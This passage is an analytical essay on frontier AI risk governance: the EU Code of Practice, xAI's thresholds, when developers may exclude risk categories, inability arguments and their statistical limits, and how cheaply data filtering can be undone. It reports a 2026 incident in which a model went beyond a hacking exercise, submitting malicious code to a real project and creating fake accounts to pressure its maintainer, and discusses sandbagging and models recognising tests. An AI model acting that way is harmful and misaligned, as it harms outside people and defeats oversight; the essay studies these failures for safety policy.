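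The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. In the cyber example, a developer that thought the true added risk might be double its estimate would plan for 1.2 added successes a year and need safeguards that removed 92% of them. Any allowance for safeguards failing would be extra. A twofold margin would still be far too small to cover the tenfold disagreement that Murray and colleagues found.

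Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model. It must also report to the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might specify that its cyber assessment assumes no more than 200 capable groups.

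A developer can fill in all the Code's headings without achieving much. METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code, but warns that it doesn't believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers still partly write the definitions that the Office enforces, and that these are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show what each company means by "safe" and when it stops testing, without requiring every company to make the same choice. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised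 National Security* is more critical, arguing that because society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, developers have been able to adopt unverifiable thresholds that only look like those of established safety engineering.

### Do xAI's numbers express a tolerance?

xAI, the developer of Grok, published two numerical thresholds in August 2025, so its framework is a useful test of these ideas. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) called them "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

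The first threshold is a control indicator, because it measures how well the model and its filters refuse dangerous requests. xAI identified the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which it would withhold help, but it didn't publish an estimate of how much a 5% answer rate would increase the chance of an attack. It also applied the same rate regardless of how much virology a model knows, although a rate that is safe for a model that knows little could be dangerously high for one that knows a lot.

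An average also doesn't show which questions the model answered or how many times a determined person would try. If every rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But attackers also share the wordings that work.

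xAI came closer to a tolerance in the same document when it defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That definition gives a severity, but for the probability xAI referred only to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". It had therefore stated how bad the harm would be and how well one safeguard had to work, but not the probability it would accept or the reasoning that connected them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks for that reasoning in the form of a risk model showing why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

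The MASK threshold is further from being a tolerance. MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, which might contribute to loss of control, so it could be one risk indicator among several. But xAI described no scenario in which a model that lies 49% of the time is acceptably safe and one that lies 51% isn't. A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment (disastrous behaviour by a model whose goals differ from what people intended). This may be too strong, because a model that lies under pressure is harder to oversee, but a model could be perfectly honest on MASK and still be dangerous in other ways.

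According to the LessWrong version of the post, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework, and the model's documentation gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the threshold. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first point has some force, since a weaker model can do less damage by lying. The second is less reassuring about loss of control, because a coding agent can run programs and change files, which a chatbot often can't. If a company can waive its criterion whenever it considers a model low-risk, its tolerance is really that judgement, and exceeding the threshold only prompts the company to make it.

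xAI kept both thresholds in its next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. It replaced its own definition of catastrophe with California's, which lowered the figure from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries. It still attached no probability.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, is much closer to the EU Code. It covers all four specified risks, including manipulation, and commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", adds safety margins and makes an overall judgement. But the section on accepting risk does not define the tiers or give the size of the margins. The section on loss of control refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming MASK or any other.

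In August 2025, anyone could compare 71.9% with xAI's limit of 50%. The acceptance section of the 2026 framework contains no figure that would allow the same comparison for the next Grok model. The new framework does cover more risks than the old one, and dropping MASK as the main criterion for loss of control may well have been an improvement. The AI Office may also know more than the public, because the Code entitles it to an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework.

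## When may a developer leave a category out?

Writing scenarios, setting tolerances and testing against them take specialists and time, and a developer gains little from this work when its model plainly can't cause the harm. Most rules therefore let developers leave some risks out, but they differ on which risks and on how sure the developer has to be.

In the EU, the question of leaving a category out arises only for models above the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers of general-purpose models below it have transparency and copyright duties, as CSET notes, but they don't normally have to argue that their models can't help anyone build a weapon. Exclusion matters most for models that are above the threshold but are specialised or much less capable than the best models.

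### From no exceptions to no explanation

The EU Code is strictest about its four specified risks. Under Measure 2.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a signatory must identify all four for every model, whatever its capabilities, so it must include chemical weapons even for a model that can't do school chemistry. It must then develop scenarios for each risk, analyse it and define tiers.

The entry may be short, though, because one of the Code's recitals (introductory clauses that guide its interpretation) allows less advanced methods if they are enough for a systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out". For example, a developer might use a cheap multiple-choice chemistry test instead of a month of expert testing. It is unclear how far the recital helps, because Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

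A developer with a weak model still has to keep chemical weapons on its list and argue that the model falls below the tiers at which the risk becomes serious. The testing might be much the same as if it had left the category out, but the tiers will already be in place when the developer trains its next model.

Campos and colleagues would have a developer start from the risks in published catalogues, such as the AI Risk Repository. The developer could exclude any of these risks, but only if there is "scientific agreement that the specific risk is negligible or unlikely to apply" to the model, and it would have to document its reasons.

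This condition is hard to apply. Scientists can't have a shared view of a particular model that nobody outside the company has seen, though they can agree that a certain kind of model can't do something. Where the evidence is thin, as it is for biological attacks, they may not agree about any capable model, and the developer would have to include the risk. "Negligible" and "unlikely to apply" are also different grounds for leaving a risk out. A risk may be unlikely to apply because of a fact about the model, such as an inability to write working code. Whether it is negligible depends partly on how much harm somebody is willing to ignore, so calling a risk negligible already involves setting a tolerance.

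The EU Code is more permissive about risks beyond the four it specifies. A signatory must consider any that "could stem from the model and be systemic", drawing on examples that range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and non-human welfare. After analysis, it can leave out any it doesn't judge systemic.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers harm to fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the March 2025 draft still left risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy off its selected list. The final Code didn't add them to its four specified risks, so a developer can leave them out in this way, but it can't do the same with manipulation, which is one of the four, even if its model has few users and little persuasive ability.

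The Code doesn't expressly require a signatory to give a reason for each risk it leaves out. A signatory uses its Model Report, the safety document it gives the AI Office, to describe the process it followed and the systemic risks it found. The August 2025 version of METR's sample framework goes further and commits the developer to publish in its model cards (documents that describe a model to the public) its reasons for "including or excluding" particular risks.

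No widely used code seems to have adopted the simplest test for leaving a risk out, which is that a system "cannot reasonably pose" it, though the EU's phrase "could stem from the model" comes close. Barrett and colleagues instead ask developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and abuses. Their minimum steps don't include a test for excluding risks, so a developer who wanted to leave one out would most naturally argue that nobody could reasonably foresee it. They also want developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure, so lacking a good way to measure loss of control would not be a reason to omit it.

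Company frameworks are the loosest, since a company that writes its own list can omit a category without explanation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public framework for some of the developers it assessed. Companies also give some risks an intermediate status. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "Research Categories" alongside the risks it tracks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the thresholds for these categories less developed. Anthropic's undecided cyber threshold had a similar status, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists it as "provisional". Giving a risk an intermediate status is more honest than not mentioning the risk, but a company that hasn't decided on a threshold has no evidence yet that its model is below it.

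A developer can also leave out part of a category. METR's first sample framework has a CBRN heading, but its threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR says it left out radiological weapons because even a successful attack would probably kill few people. It gives no reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. The reason for leaving out radiological weapons is sound, but it concerns the size of the harm, not the model's abilities. A developer using this reasoning has decided to tolerate the risk, since its model might still be very good at helping someone build a dirty bomb.

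### A shortcut for similar models

The EU Code exempts a developer from some duties for a model that closely resembles one with acceptable risks and counts as "similarly safe or safer". This could apply when a developer has fully assessed its flagship model and then releases a smaller, cheaper version. Repeating every test on the smaller model would take time that staff could spend on the next flagship.

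The flagship must first qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally, this means it has gone through the full assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The developer must also know the flagship's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model is exempt from the assessment requirement if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This avoids a backlog of old models, but developers of new models can then rely on the record of an older model that never had a full assessment. The exemption probably matters less each year, as fewer new models score below a mid-2025 model on every relevant test.

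For the smaller model to count as similarly safe, it must meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model causes the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
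- The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their design, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount. It also has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

These conditions apply separately to each risk. Suppose the flagship scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and 45% on hacking exercises. The smaller model scores 50% on the first and, because the developer gave it extra training in programming, 52% on the second. The smaller model could count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. If the developer also published the smaller model's weights, it might not qualify for either risk, because users could remove safeguards that the developer controls on the flagship.

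Only the benchmark condition produces a number. The other two depend on what the developer foresees and knows, so a developer that investigates less can meet them more easily. The Code limits this problem by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and the developer must justify in its Model Report how both models meet the criteria.

For a similarly safe model, the Code relaxes these duties:

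| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updated Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies |
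| Published summary of the safety framework | If all the developer's models qualify |

A developer whose model qualifies for the shortcut must still identify each risk, define tiers for it, decide whether it is acceptable and send the AI Office a report. The shortcut therefore reduces the work of an assessment but doesn't let the developer leave out any category. It isn't clear whether a model must qualify on every risk before its developer can skip the published summary of the report.

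A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is much better at finding software flaws than its developer thought. The developer of the similar model then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. Six months is a long time in AI development, but the duty to keep risks acceptable continues throughout, so a developer that learns its model is dangerous can't wait until the deadline to act.

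Small increases in risk could also build up if each model served as the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the shortcut hasn't.

In the March 2025 version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission told signatories to take account of "safe originator models", from which other models are derived, when they analysed risks. METR's sample based on that draft describes "safely derived models", which a developer makes by slightly modifying a model it has already assessed. In its response, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, welcomed the draft's attempt to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

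The final Code doesn't require the two models to be related. A developer can use any model, including another company's, if it has the weights and all the other information it would need for a full assessment. This corrects a weakness in relying on ancestry, because a little extra training can make a model more dangerous than the one it came from. But it also makes the benchmarks more important. A developer usually knows exactly what it changed in a derived model, whereas two unrelated models with the same scores may differ in ways that no quick test detects.

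### "The model can't do it"

A developer that wants to leave out chemical weapons might argue that its model can't help make them, that filters block such requests, that other models already give the same help, or that customers are responsible for misuse. People easily confuse these arguments, but only the first can support leaving the category out.

Inability is a fact about the model, so evidence can in principle establish it without anybody deciding how many deaths are acceptable. But good evidence is hard to get, because a model that fails a simple test may succeed with better prompts, more tools or further training. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The Code's references to a model also generally include versions with few or no safeguards, so a claim of inability has to hold for those too.

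The argument works best for risks that depend mainly on a model's capabilities, such as help with a difficult chemical synthesis. It is weaker for manipulation, where a moderately persuasive model could do a lot of harm if hundreds of millions of people used it. It hardly works for discrimination, since even a model with limited capabilities can be biased. The Code reflects this by listing a model's tendencies and its number of users as sources of risk alongside its capabilities.

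### "The safeguards stop it"

A developer that relies on safeguards has conceded that the model has the dangerous capability. It may still have very good reasons to release the model, but someone has to decide how often the safeguards can fail, and that requires a tolerance. If the developer left the category out because its filters worked well, it would have no limit to judge the filters against when attackers got around them.

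The Code makes it harder to confuse the two arguments. In its Model Report, a signatory must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers bring out everything the model can do. If the risks are much higher in the second case, the safeguards are keeping them low.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a borderline case because the Code lists it as a safeguard, but its purpose is to stop the model from acquiring the ability. A developer that filtered out virology papers could reasonably claim that its model lacks the ability if the model remained unhelpful even after users supplied the papers or trained it further on them. If either step easily gave the model the ability, the filtering would only be a safeguard, and the developer should keep the category.

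### "Other models already do it"

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, but exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

The argument is fairly strong here because the duty concerns only theft. The comparison is also stable, because no company can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A comparison with the filters on a rival's online service would be less stable, since the rival could improve them at any time.

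The exemption removes only the security duty. The developer must still assess all four specified risks, and rightly so, because the downloadable model may itself be dangerous. If that model gives a novice real help with growing a pathogen, a slightly weaker one could give almost the same help and be exempt from the security rules. The comparison shows that one more such model adds little to the danger, which may be a reason to tolerate the risk, but it doesn't show that the weaker model can't pose that risk.

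The shortcut for similar models is stricter than the security exemption about which models a developer can use for comparison. Under the shortcut, there must be no reasonable grounds to consider the comparison model's risks unacceptable. The security exemption allows a comparison with any downloadable model, however dangerous.

Even for theft, the exemption is loosely drafted, because it refers to capabilities in general rather than the abilities behind each risk. A specialised model might be worse than a downloadable one at programming, law and conversation but much better at designing proteins. Its developer might call it inferior overall, even though it would be well worth stealing. The security commitment in the March draft had no such exemption and set a minimum standard of protection against well-resourced criminals and other non-state groups.

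If a developer could leave a category out because other companies' models already had the same dangerous abilities, then once one company released such a model, no later developer would have to set a limit. The risks would add up across companies without anyone tracking the total. This reason for exclusion also doesn't work at all for loss of control, because one company's model escaping onto outside computers doesn't make it any safer for a second model to escape.

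### "It's somebody else's responsibility"

This argument is sometimes right about who should do a job. A hospital may well be the right party to catch errors in its triage software, under the principle Barrett and colleagues propose, but giving the hospital that job doesn't change what the model can do.

The EU Code requires developers to consider what could happen after they sell access to a model, including what software and computing power others could foreseeably combine with it. They also have to test the model with the tools they expect customers to give it. The chairs of the March draft thought a company that modifies another company's model should have duties only for its modifications. A customer that adds a medical database would therefore not become responsible for information about toxins that the model could already provide.

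A customer's safeguards can help show that a risk is tolerable if the developer knows what they are and has reason to think they work. Otherwise, each company may assume that another has dealt with the risk. A contract that makes the customer liable doesn't help much, since few customers could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

### Who has to prove it?

Both the EU Code and Campos and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the model, the training records and the test results, and it benefits from a shorter list. Wrongly keeping a category wastes some testing, but a developer that wrongly drops one stops looking for that risk, so its own tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

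One objection to requiring developers to rule out a risk "conclusively" is that nobody can prove a negative. Read literally, the requirement could force a small company to spend months showing that a mediocre model lacks expert knowledge of weapons. The Code partly addresses this through a principle of proportionality, under which the depth of an assessment should match the risk. It also lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their Model Reports. A sensible reading is that a developer needs less evidence the further its model falls below a dangerous level of ability. The Code also adopts the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, so missing evidence shouldn't count in favour of leaving a risk out.

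The main outside reviewer is the AI Office, which normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The Code doesn't make release conditional on the Office's approval. But the report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. These samples would help the Office notice, for example, that a model failed a chemistry test because it refused to answer rather than because it lacked the knowledge. The Commission's enforcement powers also include recalls and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

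Outside review is weakest when a developer uses the shortcut. Once the developer decides that a model is similarly safe, it no longer needs independent evaluators or a published summary, so the AI Office may be the only outsider that sees the claim. An independent evaluator would be well placed to find any hidden difference that makes the claim wrong. Having one check a sample of these claims would take much less work than evaluating every model in full.

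A signatory that drops a risk after its own analysis may keep its reasons in its internal files. It must record the key decisions in its risk assessment and provide them if the AI Office asks. Campos and colleagues also want internal auditors, independent of the people building the model, who can challenge such decisions before anyone outside the company sees them.

### What should reopen the decision?

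An exclusion applies to a particular model at a particular time. A company might reasonably leave cyberattacks out for a small translation model and still need a strict limit for its flagship. Even for the same model, the answer can change after release. The Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples would work equally well as grounds for reopening an exclusion:

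- The model's abilities or tendencies change, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People start to use the model differently or build it into new systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Better tests become available, or the old ones turn out to be misleading.
- One of the conditions under which the developer said its reasoning would fail comes about.

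If the developer changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" amount of time.

These grounds work only if somebody notices that one of them has occurred. Fixed review dates are also useful because attackers may find new ways to use an old model without anyone reporting an incident. The Code requires a new report every six months for a developer's most capable models, but not for one that is similarly safe on every identified risk. Assessing the developer's whole framework at least once a year provides some backup, but that assessment focuses on the company's processes and how well the company follows them.

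Reopening a decision to exclude a category is least useful for a model with downloadable weights. The developer can't see most of the ways people modify the model and can't recall the copies if the exclusion turns out to be wrong. Before release, the developer therefore has to allow for the tools and training that others may add later, which requires a wider safety margin.

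## What evidence can show that a system cannot reasonably pose a risk?

It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a failure may only mean that the test was poor. A developer that wants to leave out a risk category therefore needs an argument that the system cannot reasonably pose that risk, as well as low test scores.

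The usual evidence is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarizes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason for thinking a model safe, and they require the argument to hold even without safeguards.

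### Four steps, and how each can fail

The developer first describes the ways harm could occur and identifies a capability that each of them depends on. It then tests the model for that capability with strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the most the model can do. If the model still falls short by a comfortable margin, the developer concludes that the capability is absent.

For the first step, Goemans and colleagues combine an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test every combination, so they suggest focusing on the easiest attacks. If a model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it probably won't help much with harder attacks either.

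Starting with the easiest attacks can go wrong if the developer doesn't know about an attack method, perhaps because a government keeps it secret. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist for cyber inability arguments that includes considering at least one threat not discussed in the literature. Starting with the easiest attacks also works badly for specialised models, because a model that designs proteins, for example, may be very useful to an expert even if it is useless to a beginner.

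Part of the template's argument rests on monitoring. The developer watches for entirely new kinds of cyberattack after release, rather than trying to rule them out by testing, and must be able to take the model offline quickly. This is sensible for an online service but fails for a model that people have already downloaded.

In the second step, the developer looks for the points where attackers usually get stuck. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) suggests testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas, help acquire materials and equipment, help design and formulate a weapon, help release it, or carry out biological research autonomously.

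The number of these steps a model must fail before a risk can be excluded depends on who would cause the harm. Failing at one indispensable step is enough to stop a model acting alone, but a person using the model may be able to do that step without help. Someone who already has a pathogen and a laboratory doesn't need a model that can order supplies, but may badly need one that can explain why a culture keeps dying. To exclude biological weapons, a developer therefore has to show that its model gives no significant help at any of the points where attackers get stuck.

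Testing, the third step, relies on tasks that stand in for the real ability, such as capture-the-flag exercises for hacking. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how people do on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues want to know what a non-expert and an apprentice would each score with only an internet search. They warn that a company under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly, and that separate scores can miss what a model achieves by combining its abilities. A test can also be circular. In an example from the 2025 checklist, the people who built an evaluation assumed from the start that AI systems lacked the ability it tested.

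For biology, the Frontier Model Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evaluations would. Companies also used different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared a model's help with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever was currently available. A baseline fixed to a past year is safer for deciding which risks to exclude, because a baseline of current tools rises as other models become more dangerous.

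When an inability claim is wrong, the most likely reason is probably weak elicitation. Thorough elicitation involves repeatedly improving the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser and software that lets it work through long tasks, and training it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Goemans and colleagues would continue until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons and extra effort brings little improvement. They accept less effort when the worry is an unskilled attacker. For a hostile state, even the best effort may be too little, because the state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on.

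The last step is to leave a margin by setting the pass mark well below the dangerous score. The margin has no standard size, but one reasonable guide is how much the developer's own elicitation raised the model's score. Suppose 60% is the dangerous score, and better prompts and tools raised a model from 20% to 35%. If outsiders found one more improvement of that size, the model would reach 50%, and with two it would reach 65%. The developer could not safely exclude the category on those figures, even though the model scored little more than half the dangerous level.

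Doubts about the four steps also add up. A developer that was 95% sure of each step, and whose doubts were independent, would be only about 81% sure of the conclusion.

### What sixty clean failures can prove

Suppose a model fails at a task every time. Its true success rate might still be above zero, because the tester may have been unlucky. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

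*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a system fails all 60 attempts, its true success rate could therefore still be 5% (3/60).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this would allow in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 150 |
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone growing a pathogen may manage only a few attempts, each taking weeks, while a hacking agent can try thousands of times unattended. A tester would need to see more than 58,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success. Developers are unlikely to run that many difficult hacking tasks, so for cyberattacks the argument usually has to rely on how far the model falls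 short of succeeding as well as how often it fails.

The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester runs six tasks ten times each and the system fails every time, we may learn little more about a seventh task from those 60 failures than from six. After six failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 39%.

A larger problem is that the bound covers only the conditions of the test. A model that fails 3,000 times with a poor prompt and no web access may still succeed with a good prompt and a browser, just as sixty dry days in July are very little help in estimating the chance of rain in November. More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance, so they can't make up for running the wrong test.

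Partial progress can reveal a danger that a count of complete successes would miss, because a model that regularly gets most of the way through an attack may need only a little human help to finish it. Government agencies measured how far models got through a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reports that the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 averaged 17 and 11.

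After even one genuine success at a task, however, the developer can no longer argue that the system is unable to do it. The developer can still argue that successes are too rare to matter, but then it needs a tolerance that specifies how rare they must be.

### Why a sound result can expire

Even a careful test can go out of date if a model's weights are public, because other people may train the model further with data or techniques that the developer didn't have. The developer should therefore try the most plausible kinds of fine-tuning itself before claiming that such a model lacks an ability.

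New tools can have a similar effect without further training. A model with little knowledge of chemistry may do much better with a search engine, and one that loses track of long tasks may do better with software that stores its notes.

Cheaper computing lets people afford more attempts. Suppose the evidence shows that a model succeeds in at most 1% of attempts, and an attacker's budget pays for 50. The attacker would then average at most half a success. If the price per attempt falls by 90%, the same budget pays for 500 attempts and an average of up to five successes, even though the model is the same.

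A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of that time could deliberately underperform. They suggested checking for this by fine-tuning the model, since a model that was deliberately underperforming would have to keep doing so while training rewarded success. The check can fail if the training examples are poor, or if the model doesn't apply what it learns to new tasks. Evaluators now have more reason to worry, because several recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

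The pace of change in a system's surroundings can be partly measured. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Abilities that only a few companies can supply today may therefore be available to anyone within about half a year, and people could use them to produce tools and training data for weaker models.

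### Does removing the data remove the ability?

Some developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This justifies excluding a risk only if the model stays unhelpful after someone supplies the material or trains the model on it.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model, whose weights it planned to publish, wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

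The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot measured a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7%, so the removal may still have achieved what the company wanted. But the result does not justify leaving cyberattacks out, because even Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%, could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems in the agencies' tests described by TechInformed, once somebody had directed it and given it network access.

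The removal probably had little effect partly because it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that is very good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

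Filtering is more likely to work for biology, because a developer can remove a lot of virology without making the model worse at other things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of related knowledge, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

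The missing knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

But the filtered models could use dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them summaries of biology papers, the models answered questions about the contents well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. None of the defences survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it. That is a fair point about a small model answering simple questions, but a frontier model might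 combine twenty papers and work out why an experiment had failed.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering was therefore effective, and its effect was greater in larger models.

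The filter was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for less than $80 of computing. Even fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, brought the model 63% of the way back to the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. That filter's resistance to 10,000 steps of training is impressive for an AI safeguard, but a determined attacker could easily afford to overcome it.

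Both studies measured knowledge or prediction, not the ability to make a weapon. Undoing a filter cost more for larger models, and that cost might become a real obstacle for models hundreds of times larger. For now, filtering fails when someone supplies the missing material or trains the model further, so a developer should count it as a safeguard and keep the risk category. These attacks are cheap enough for any developer to try on its own model before release.

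### "The model knows it would be wrong"

For loss of control, a developer might instead accept that its model could attack people or escape oversight, but argue that the model understands why this would be wrong and says so whenever asked. Goemans and colleagues class this as an argument from trustworthiness, not inability. An incident in 2026 shows that a model's own statements are weak evidence of trustworthiness.

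In July, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

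During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would stop if it had better information. They recreated the situation with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

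After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs. Before they added that instruction, the model's own judgement that the attack was harmful had made no visible difference. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

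So a developer can't exclude loss of control by interviewing its model. Training may affect a model's answers to questions about an attack differently from its decisions in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this explanation but couldn't confirm it without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Four others did so in at most 8% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

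Neither count of zero attacks would support excluding the risk. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave better reasons, such as the attack being out of scope. But they also suspected that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that. The 3/*n* bound would therefore apply at most to situations that the model recognises as tests.

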